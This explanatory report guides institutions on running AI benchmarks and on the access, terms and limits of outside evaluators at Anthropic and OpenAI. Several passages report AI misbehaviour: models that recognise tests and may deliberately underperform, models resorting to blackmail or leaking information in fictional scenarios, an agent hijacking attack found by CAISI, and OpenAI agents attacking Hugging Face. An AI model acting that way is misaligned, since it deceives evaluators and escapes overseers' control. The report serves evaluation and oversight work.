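Comparing a result with a published score helps detect a bad prompt format or a poorly configured model. Hosting companies sometimes store a model's parameters less precisely to save memory, or limit how much text it can process. But small samples can raise false alarms. A model with a true accuracy of 80% could easily score eight points higher or lower on 100 items, so a five-point gap is weak evidence of a fault. Reducing that margin to five points takes about 250 items.

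The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. A transcript sometimes shows this, for instance when it includes a remark that a request looks like an evaluation. The network asks evaluators to report such remarks, but warns that a model may detect a test without mentioning it.

### Fixing the settings and running the full test

Once the ten items work, the tester should write down the settings and keep them fixed. These include the versions of the model and the judge, the temperature, the reasoning effort, the length limit and the number of trials. The tester should also write down what counts as a pass, such as the council's 5% limit, before running the test, so that the limit is harder to change once the score is known.

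A temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers, because the way a supplier groups requests for processing can also affect them. Abbas and colleagues therefore measure this variation before choosing the number of trials. They run 100 random items ten times each and calculate two figures:

- W is the average variance between answers to the same item.
- B is the variance between the average scores of different items.

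They then choose a number of trials, K, that makes W/K much smaller than B. If W is 0.02 and B is 0.05, a single trial gives a W/K of 0.02, or 40% of B. Four trials reduce it to 0.005, or 10% of B, and further trials would add little. At the council's token prices, this experiment costs about $9.

The tester can start the full run with 100 items and check the results before running the rest. Afterwards, the number of labels should equal the number of items times the number of trials. Suppose the harness returns 1,164 labels for 1,200 items with one trial each, and 30 of them are failures. The failure rate appears to be 2.6%, but it would be 5.5% if the 36 missing items were failures too. The tester should find out what happened to them before reporting a score.

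When staff check answers by hand, they should not see the judge's label until they have chosen their own, or they may simply agree with it. Having two people label the same 30 answers will show whether the definition of a wrong answer is clear enough. If they often disagree, they should settle the definition before continuing.

### What to keep

The final score is not enough for an auditor to repeat or challenge the test. The network recommends keeping the full logs of both the target model and the judge. The archive should also contain:

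- the items, their right answers and the licences;
- the supplier's permission to run the test;
- the versions of the model, judge, harness and benchmark, and the name of the hosting company;
- the written plan, with every later change and the reason for it;
- the labels from people as well as from the judge.

The team should label each log with its purpose, such as "trial run" or "final test". Without a label, somebody may later mistake a failed trial for the result, or suspect the institution of choosing the best of several runs. A colleague who did not run the test should try to recalculate the score from the archive, which will quickly reveal missing files.

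The team should restrict access to the archive, since it contains harmful text and the private questions. A public body should also ask its lawyer whether a freedom of information request could force it to release the questions.

### What official guidance asks for

NIST's guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, is voluntary and written mainly for technical staff. The latest version is a draft from January 2026, and NIST accepted comments on it until 31 March.

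Under NIST's draft, as summarised by Smith (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, evaluators should record what they want to measure, whether the benchmark measures it directly or only something related, and how they will use the result. They should also treat internet access as an important decision, report a margin of error and avoid claims that go beyond the test. According to the draft, automated benchmarks work best for structured tasks with verifiable answers. The council's questions about permits fit that description well, but judgements about offensive content are more subjective.

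The draft of NIST AI 800-2 may be difficult for people who only read test results. The Box Commons, an outside organisation, asked NIST in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) to consider non-technical readers and to treat the safety of a model's behaviour as a separate subject.

The International Network's guidance, published in July 2026, builds on NIST's draft. It gives more detail on how to draw out a model's abilities, but does not cover refusal tests, attacks on safeguards, propensity tests or human studies, and refers readers elsewhere for most questions about agents. The council's tests for offensive content and over-refusal therefore fall largely outside its scope, although its advice on logs and trial runs still applies. The network also does not say which steps evaluators should prioritise when they lack the resources to do them all.

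IMDA's starter kit fits the council's needs better because it deals with finished applications. It recommends at least 30–50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a broader one. These numbers are reasonable for finding obvious problems, but 50 prompts are too few to test against the council's 5% limit.

The kit also recommends testing the parts of an application separately, because a chatbot can give the right answer after retrieving the wrong document. The council could ask its supplier for the passages the chatbot retrieved for 20 correct answers and check whether they support those answers. If they don't, the chatbot may be relying on what the model learned in training, and it could keep giving the old answer after a local rule changes.

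Official figures need checking too. A footnote in the kit states that about 10,000 prompts are enough to detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. But 10,000 independent prompts have only a 63% chance of producing at least one such failure, and raising that chance to 99.99% takes about 92,000.

In August 2026, NIST also published a draft on designing custom tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations that want to build an assessment around their own objectives. This is close to what the council needs for its local questions, but NIST was still collecting comments in early October.

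### Evidence on use by non-specialists

There is little direct evidence that small organisations can run these tests well. The closest comes from Singapore, where IMDA drew on a pilot in which more than 30 companies from various sectors took part in testing real applications, and received comments from more than 60 companies. This shows that businesses outside the AI laboratories are interested in testing and can take part in it, but not whether a council's IT officer, working alone, would get the same result as a specialist.

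Research on Inspect Evals has focused on experts. In 2025 Arcadia Impact interviewed more than a dozen researchers and engineers from organisations such as the UK AI Security Institute, Epoch and the University of Oxford. It then collected detailed comments from eight staff at the UK and US government institutes. Even these professional evaluators reported crashes and unnoticed faults, so beginners can expect at least as many. The published research seems to include no comparable interviews with auditors or surveys of small firms that have tried the tools.

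According to FedScoop, NIST's testing centre agreed in March 2026 to help a large public body, the General Services Administration, choose and interpret benchmarks and run hands-on tests. The two bodies plan to produce guidelines and checklists for other agencies, and these might eventually be useful to councils too.

Until better evidence exists, the council should limit the time it spends on set-up. If staff still cannot get ten readable transcripts after the full 16 hours, they should stop working on the harness. They can type the 200 local questions into the chatbot by hand and check every answer themselves. This would take about 14 hours and require no software beyond a spreadsheet.

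## What a benchmark score can and cannot support

If a judge labels 970 of 1,000 answers safe, the tester knows how one system answered one set of prompts in one run. A decision to launch a chatbot, or to accept a developer's claim, concerns what the system will do for real people over the coming months. Getting from the score to the decision takes four assumptions:

1. The items measure the risk that matters to the decision.
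2. The tested model behaves like the application that people will use.
3. Real users ask for the kinds of things in the test.
4. The next version will behave like the tested one.

A larger sample reduces sampling error and a better judge makes fewer mistakes, but neither makes these assumptions true. A bad result depends on them less than a good one does. If the council's chatbot tells a tester that landlords may refuse housing vouchers, the council knows that the chatbot can give residents that answer, whatever else the test missed.

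### From the items to the risk

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that safety benchmarks on the same topic often agreed only weakly on how models rank. Two benchmarks that both measure bias, for example, should rank models in roughly the same order. The study ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and compared rankings after grouping the safety benchmarks under seven headings, including bias and refusal.

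Weak agreement between these benchmarks means that a good result on one bias test is poor evidence about another. It does not prove that any of them is faulty, since two developers can mean different things by "bias". Rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model, so a buyer may mistake good reasoning for a lack of bias.

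Two benchmarks can agree much more closely when they test the same narrow behaviour. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, both of which reward strict refusal. But a single factor explained only 47% of the variation in models' results on eight safety benchmarks, while three factors explained 77%. A claim about how often a model refuses harmful requests is therefore easier to support than a claim about its overall safety.

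Agent tests can also give conflicting results. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran three of them on the same 18 models. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored best on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. The same model scored worst on one measure from R-Judge, in which a model reads records of agents' actions and picks out the unsafe ones, because it labelled 96% of the harmless records unsafe. AgentHarm's main score also doesn't account for whether the agent refused, so a model that tries to do harm and fails can look as safe as one that refuses.

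Another weakness of R-Judge's headline score, F1, is that a program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues compared.

Even items that measure the right behaviour may not show how serious a failure is, because most of the 210 benchmarks reviewed in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* only count passes and failures. The few with a justified severity scale base it on earlier research, industry standards or AI companies' usage policies. The other severity scales come from the benchmark developers' judgement or a language model's labels, or have no stated basis. The paper recommends the public scale that computer security specialists use to rate software flaws as an example.

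### From the tested model to the application

*AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3 models refused fewer than 20% of requests for advice in regulated fields such as medicine, finance and law. The paper also notes that its benchmark tests the model alone, whereas a real service may have a person who checks the advice. The result is a good reason for a company building on one of these models to add safeguards, but it is not evidence that any particular product gives dangerous advice.

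An application can also be worse than its model, for instance if it searches outdated documents. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities that drew on a conference of more than 100 people, says that good standard tests are hard to develop partly because research benchmarks cannot capture real-world complexity.

The council avoids this assumption by testing the chatbot itself. A published score for the underlying model can still help the council decide what to ask suppliers. If the model often complies with requests for hateful text, the council can ask what filter the supplier has added and test that filter.

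### From test prompts to real users

Of the 210 benchmarks, 143 give the model a single message and score a single answer. Residents ask follow-up questions, misspell the names of forms and leave out details the chatbot needs. They also make some requests far more often than others, and an ordinary benchmark score does not reflect this.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* proposes a correction for the last problem:

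exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real messages that make such a request

The refusal rates come from AIR-Bench. The shares come from *WildChat* (2024), a collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. For Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, the formula gives these results:

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real messages | Exposure | Per 100,000 messages |
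|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 0.0115 | 1,150 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 0.0012 | 120 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.00007 | 7 |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.00001 | 1 |

The refusal rates for sexual content and violence are about four percentage points apart, but exposure to sexual content is nearly ten times as high, mainly because users asked for it 7.5 times as often. These figures are based on the paper's appendix. A table in the main text swaps the two categories' refusal rates and results, but not their shares of messages. With the swapped refusal rates, the formula would give 0.0090 for sexual content and 0.0015 for violence, so sexual content has the higher exposure either way.

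The shares are a weak point because they come from *WildChat*, which contains more toxic messages than other collections of chatbot conversations. Of its toxic user messages, 88.51% are sexual, and people asking a council about waste collection will behave differently. Errors by the automatic moderation tool used to count the messages also affect the shares.

The two halves of the formula are also based on different kinds of requests. A language model wrote most of AIR-Bench's prompts, while some WildChat users pasted in long jailbreaks that ordered the chatbot to write explicit stories. A model could refuse nearly all of the AIR-Bench prompts but few of the jailbreaks. AIR-Bench also counts an ambiguous answer as a failure to refuse, so some of the "exposure" may be harmless text.

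The formula is still useful for deciding where to spend staff time, if the institution replaces WildChat's shares with its own. Suppose one message in 10,000 to the council's chatbot asks for sexual content, and the chatbot refuses these requests as often as Claude 3 Haiku does. It would answer about two such requests in every 100,000 messages. If half of all messages concern local rules and the chatbot gets 2% of those wrong, it would give 1,000 wrong answers in every 100,000 messages. The council should therefore spend most of its checking time on local rules. It should still test for offensive content, because someone who finds a prompt that works can share it, and one screenshot may embarrass the council.

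### Why exposure is not harm

The exposure formula counts an explicit story and a useful answer about planning an attack as one message each, although the story may do no harm to the adult who asked for it and the answer could contribute to several deaths. To estimate harm, an institution also needs to know what people do with the answers and how bad the consequences are.

The same paper tries this for copyright, using an imaginary service with 1,000 daily users who each send ten messages a day. Its figures give the following chain:

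| Step | Figure | Result per year |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1,000 users × 10 messages × 365 days | 3,650,000 |
| Messages that use a jailbreak | 1% | 36,500 |
| Failures by GPT-4 Turbo on HarmBench's copyright items | 0.6% | 219 |
| Failures that lead to a lawsuit | 0.2% | 0.44 |
| Typical award | $31,591 | About $13,800 |

The researchers round the result to $10,000 and describe it as an illustration. The figure could be far too high, because the calculation assumes that every jailbreak is a request for copyrighted text. It also takes the 0.2% from the ratio of lawsuits to takedown notices, which assumes that a copyright owner notices and complains about every failure. The estimate implies nearly one lawsuit every two years, which seems implausible for such a small service.

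Using the ordinary average award, however, would raise the estimate. The $31,591 is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to the few very large awards. If awards follow a bell curve on that scale, the ordinary average is about $400,000, and the estimated annual cost would be more than ten times higher. A calculation like this can help identify which unknown affects the estimate most, but its result should not go into a budget.

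Estimates of total harm also depend on how many people use a product. In a second example, the researchers tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers' mental health problems. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts. But the researchers estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, largely because they assumed that ChatGPT had 59% of users and Claude 3%. A regulator could use this comparison to decide which company to examine first. It would not help a school choose between the two products, because its pupils would use whichever one it bought.

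### From this version to the next

A supplier can change a model without changing its name. *AIR-Bench 2024* compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on types of request that OpenAI's policies restricted. The average refusal rate fell from above 60% in the older versions to below 40% in the newest. For self-harm, the figures in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* show a fall from 90% to 57%. An institution that had tested the first version and kept using "GPT-3.5 Turbo" would have been relying on an outdated result.

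This case is also the best argument against dismissing benchmarks altogether. AIR-Bench has many of the weaknesses described above, but it detected a large change that users could easily have missed. When a tester runs the same items with the same judge before and after an update, most of a benchmark's faults affect both results and largely cancel out. The main exception is an update that changes the style of the answers enough to change the judge's error rate.

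The benchmark cannot show whether a change is a mistake, so somebody has to read the answers that changed. OpenAI had dropped military uses from its list of restricted topics, and newer versions refused fewer than 10% of such requests, so part of the fall in refusals may have been deliberate. A model that refuses less may also be more helpful with harmless requests.

Suppose the council's chatbot answers 196 of the 200 local questions correctly before an update and 188 afterwards, with ten answers changing from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. If the update had made no real difference, changes in each direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The ten newly wrong answers are more useful than the percentage, because the council can send them to the supplier and ask for a correction.

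### Items the model has seen in training

A model may have learned the expected answers to a public benchmark during training, a problem known as contamination. The risk is widespread because 186 of the 210 benchmarks use a fixed set of items. A model that has learned the items looks safer than it is on a refusal test, but it may look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge such as WMDP, because it can choose the correct multiple-choice answer without being able to use the information.

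A tester can look for contamination by rewording 100 items and comparing the results with those on the originals, just as the council compares two versions of its chatbot. A much worse result on the reworded items suggests that the model had learned the originals. Rewording can also change what an item tests, so a person should read the items whose results changed.

Song and colleagues recommend keeping test materials secure so that developers cannot train models to pass. The council's private questions stay secure as long as the supplier does not see them. Old public benchmarks are still useful for catching poor models, because a model that fails questions that have been public for years is likely to do at least as badly on new ones.

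### Models that recognise a test

A model that can distinguish tests from ordinary use may behave better when tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for signs of this ability inside six models by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one prompt of each kind, the probe would identify the test prompt more than 70% of the time in every model, compared with 50% for guessing.

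The probe shows that the information is present inside the model, but not that the model acts on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) makes a related distinction after eight experiments on 37 open models. The signals remained when the researchers reworded the prompts, so they did not depend only on particular phrases. The paper argues that benchmark-based safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the testers measured.

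Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching. But Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a research non-profit, told NPR that evaluation results remain among the industry's best evidence on safety. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to ensure that results applied outside the tested settings, but he saw strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

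How much test recognition matters depends on the claim. The council's permit questions are at little risk, because recognising a test does not help a chatbot find the correct fee for a swimming pool permit. Staff can also send the questions through the public web page in residents' own words, so they look like ordinary traffic. The regulator has a harder problem, because a model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities might deliberately do worse. The regulator can set the same task in both an obvious test and a realistic setting and compare the results, but finding no difference would not rule out deliberate underperformance if the model recognised both as tests. A harmful action counts as a failure even if the model recognised the test.

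### Safety scores that rise with general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (*Safetywashing*, 2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond a model's capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, based on its results on a dozen ordinary skill benchmarks, and calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tended to rank as less safe.

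| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what people consider right and wrong | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| BBQ, questions with a clear answer | Reading a short scene correctly | 76.8% |
| BBQ, questions without a clear answer | Avoiding stereotypes | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ruthless behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
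| Sycophancy test | Not simply agreeing with the user | −66.8% |

When a safety benchmark correlates highly with general ability, a developer can present a gain in ability as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing. A company could easily do this with BBQ by reporting a high "BBQ score" from the half that mainly tests reading. With only 26 models, the smaller correlations are uncertain, and the −37.3% is hard to distinguish from zero.

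Desai and colleagues later found the same problem with BBQ accuracy in newer models. But Wang and colleagues, also in later work, found that the link with capability can depend on how testers score a benchmark. R-Judge's F1 score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU exam results, while the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless had a correlation of 0.16. The second correlation was 0.85 when they had tested only nine models, which shows that correlations from small comparisons can be unreliable.

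More capable models can also behave worse. In the same study, models that scored higher on two knowledge tests were somewhat more likely to resort to blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios.

The criticism matters less to many buyers than it first appears. If a chatbot gives fewer false answers because its model is more capable, residents benefit just as much as if the developer had worked on truthfulness directly. However, the correlation between capability and benchmark scores undermines a developer's claim that its safety work caused the improvement. An auditor asked to confirm such a claim should look for a comparison between two versions of similar ability, one with the safety work and one without.

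### Results in other languages

An English score is weak evidence about a chatbot's answers in Spanish. Translating the benchmark may make a harmful request milder or introduce an official term that residents never use. The model may give less accurate answers in Spanish or refuse differently, and the judge may make more mistakes. Readers cannot tell from a lower Spanish score alone which of these happened.

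Research on validity is little help with tests in languages such as Hindi or Arabic. Desai and colleagues excluded benchmarks whose items did not use English or Latin characters, so their findings may not apply to these tests.

The council can measure the difference by asking the same 200 local questions in both languages. At the rates in its earlier budget, checking the translations would cost about $167 and checking the Spanish answers $500. A bilingual colleague should read every question that the chatbot answered correctly in only one language, to tell bad translations from bad answers. If the council cannot afford this, it can still use the English result, as long as it limits the claim to English and tells Spanish-speaking residents where to check an answer.

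### How to word the claim

A claim should match the test and state the number of trials and the main conditions. The examples below assume that the council's chosen chatbot got two of its 150 second-stage questions wrong. They also assume that the regulator ran the five long attack scenarios it had budgeted for on both the developer's new model and one already on sale.

| Institution | The evidence supports | The evidence does not support |
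|---|---|---|
| Council | "Before launch, staff asked this version of the chatbot 150 new questions in English about local services. It got two wrong. For similar questions, we estimate an error rate between 0.4% and 4.7%. We will repeat the test after each update." | "Independent benchmarks show that our chatbot is safe and accurate." |
| Regulator | "With up to $200 of model use per attempt, the new model failed all ten attempts at each of five simulated attacks. Its success rate in any one of them could still be as high as 26%. A model already on sale succeeded in four of 50 attempts under the same conditions." | "The new model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks and is below the developer's danger threshold." |

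The council's second claim extends the result of a test of 150 English questions to every question, language and future version. It also wrongly implies that public benchmarks covered local rules. The council should keep the date, version number and list of topics with the first claim, so that nobody repeats it after an update as if it still applied.

The regulator's second claim does not hold because ten failures in a simulated network do not show what the model could do with a better scaffold, a larger budget or a skilled human partner. The developer's threshold may concern those conditions. The older model's successes matter because they show that the attacks were possible in the test environment.

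Without a study of human participants, the regulator should describe the claim about biological weapons as unproven, not as false.

The regulator could say much more if the new model completed even one of the simulated attacks. If a specialist confirmed from the log that the success was genuine, the regulator could state that the model can carry out that attack under those conditions. The developer would then have to explain why the result is compatible with its threshold.

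## Hiring or relying on outside evaluators

An institution should stop testing for itself when it cannot get the evidence it needs, or could not interpret it. There are four common reasons:

- The risk requires expert or secret knowledge. Only a specialist can judge whether an answer would help somebody make a pathogen, and some of the relevant facts may be classified.
- The developer has not released the model. Companies use models internally before they sell them, and outsiders cannot test those without the company's help.
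- The evidence is in internal records, such as training data, incident logs or messages between staff.
- The test needs long agent runs. Somebody has to contain the agent for hours and then work out what it did.

None of these applies to the council's chatbot. If the council wants a second opinion anyway, $3,000 would buy 20 hours of a security specialist's time at $150 an hour, enough to attack the chatbot for two days and write up the results.

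All four may apply to the hypothetical regulator, but its whole budget of $84,570 would buy only 564 hours at that rate, or one person for 14 weeks. Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Those two person-years of work would cost about $600,000 at the same rate. The regulator will therefore have to rely mostly on reports that others have paid for.

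### Levels of access

An evaluator's conclusions depend on what the developer lets it see. The table runs from the least access to the most.

| Access | What the evaluator can use | What it can find out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | The product or paid interface that any customer gets | How the released system behaves | The council's test |
| Early or special | An unreleased model, or one with some safeguards off | What the model can do before release, or without protection | The US government's testing centre with ChatGPT Agent |
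| Grey box | The model and some information about its safeguards | Whether a well-informed attacker could get past them | OpenAI's plan for safeguard tests |
| Documents and interviews | Internal reports, written answers and talks with staff | Whether the developer's argument holds up | METR's review of an Anthropic risk report |
| Employee-like | Company computers, internal tools and colleagues | Problems that the developer has missed or not mentioned | METR at Anthropic |

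Early access can expose faults that no benchmark would catch. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, had early access to the product and learned how it was built. Its team later found two security flaws in the released version and at first thought attackers could not use them. The team then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

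Documents and interviews let a reviewer check whether a company's conclusion follows from what its staff know. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, Anthropic provided existing internal material, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees. But a reviewer who has all the documents and no time to run the model still has to trust the company's measurements.

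The EU's code of practice expects developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the word. An institution reading an evaluation report should therefore look for a list of what the evaluators saw.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. The company said it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets outsiders study the material and publish their conclusions.

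CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out three tiers:

1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
2. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, and the evaluators can dispute them in public.
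3. The third tier has similar publication rights, with employee-like access added. Only METR is in it.

METR's six people have desks, company computers and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's employees can share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models.

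The last exception matters most for safety, because a model's design can affect how easily anyone can monitor it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its rivals. It adds that Anthropic generally tries to share design details after an internal review if they are important enough. Even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

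Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, used the same comparison to criticise the arrangement in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argued that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice, while six people at Anthropic will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Bank examiners also work for a public authority, whereas Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement.

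METR has at least shown that it will criticise Anthropic. In May 2026 it published a review of the section on AI research and development in Anthropic's February risk report, and concluded that the section did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR thought Anthropic's survey of people about their use of its model provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic gave METR more access five months later, so METR did not lose its role as an evaluator because of the unfavourable review. This one case doesn't show that a less prominent evaluator could be as frank.

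The publication rules also suit the regulator poorly. It most needs a review of biological risk, but at Anthropic the specialists in that field are in the tier with the least freedom to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI changed its description of outside testing within a year. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described assessments that confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence for them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the company wanted assessors to "challenge our assumptions". The same document defines a safety case as a structured argument that the company is managing the risks of an activity adequately. It has to state its assumptions and any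 remaining risk, so an assessor can check it step by step.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with four organisations. The newsletter thezvi quotes many of the agreements' terms. In the table, "alignment" means whether a model does what its developers intend, and "reinforcement learning" means training in which a model earns rewards for good results.

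| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; OpenAI approves the staff whom assessors can interview |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run; a second assessment, of monitoring, still needs an agreed scope |
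| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo's terms show how such a contract can protect an evaluator. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions, and will list the questions it could not assess in its two reports.

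Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the report. These disclosures are worth looking for because they may be the only record of an employee's warning.

Critics mainly object that OpenAI is giving assessors less than the "employee-like access" its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen its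 relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) OpenAI acknowledged that METR's task is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

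Staff may also say less in interviews if they have followed a dispute at OpenAI, whichever side is right. In October, OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety, for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI disputes this.

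The assessments still have value despite these limits. Apollo will test four specific claims, such as whether training gave models any incentive to subvert OpenAI's controls, and a clear answer to a narrow question is more useful than a vague answer about safety in general. But the first phase covers alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so even a favourable report from all four assessors wouldn't settle the claims about biological weapons and cyberattacks that the regulator has to judge.

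### How much evaluators can take on

Most evaluators are small non-profits, and METR is among the best funded. In August 2026 it reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. If a year of skilled work costs $300,000 (2,000 hours at $150), that would pay for about 237 person-years, before computing and overheads. METR plans to spend the money on work including studies of AI capabilities, tests of monitoring systems, risk assessments and incident investigations.

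The UK government announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, while the US Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for the institute that became CAISI. These were initial sums, not current budgets, but the difference helps explain why other governments look to the British institute for technical work.

Paying outside evaluators more does not give them more time than the developer allows. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the three outside investigators at first had two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones. The three therefore had 18 person-days on site, compared with about 500 for Apollo's team.

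They also left much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, a member of the group, described the agents' output as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A short visit leaves less time to check such output.

Evaluators have only recently had more formal arrangements with AI companies. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes METR's early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots, for which the companies provided some non-public access and free computing. An older statement that "METR tested the model" therefore does not necessarily describe an audit. In an early evaluation of GPT-4, the testers warned that they could not reliably judge the model's risky capabilities without access to the final version and the chance to train it further.

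Security also limits the supply of outside evaluators, because an evaluator with access to several companies' secrets is an attractive target for attackers. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

Developers have discussed protections such as having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Barring simultaneous work would reduce leaks, but it would also leave some companies without a good evaluator because so few people are qualified.

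### What the law provides

#### California and Illinois

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on evaluators in September 2026. SB 813 establishes standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and AB 1405 creates a registry of evaluators. Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend in November whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to accept embedded evaluators, and whether the state should define an adequate audit. California has not yet settled when a developer must use an evaluator.

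A place on a register shows that an evaluator met the conditions for joining, but not that it employs a biologist or that a developer let it see the right records. Developers now usually pay evaluators under private contracts. Jefferson Public Radio quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator who championed the auditor bills, on the danger of this arrangement: evaluators had told her they needed to be careful because they wanted companies to let them back in.

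Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, which is too late for a regulator who has to judge a model now. Readers of the first audits will need to find out whether the auditor tested the model or only checked that the developer had followed its own written procedures.

At the federal level, the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence commits its signatory companies to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would make testing a legal requirement.

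#### The European Union

The European Commission has the strongest powers described here. Article 92 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when the Commission needs to investigate large-scale risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can request access through the model's interface or by other technical means, including source code. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

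National regulators cannot use Article 92 themselves, but the Act gives them two ways to get help:

- Under Article 69, they can call on the scientific panel, a group of experts who must be independent of AI developers. They may have to pay a fee.
- Under Article 75, an authority that is investigating a high-risk application and cannot get the information it needs about the underlying model can ask the AI Office to obtain it.

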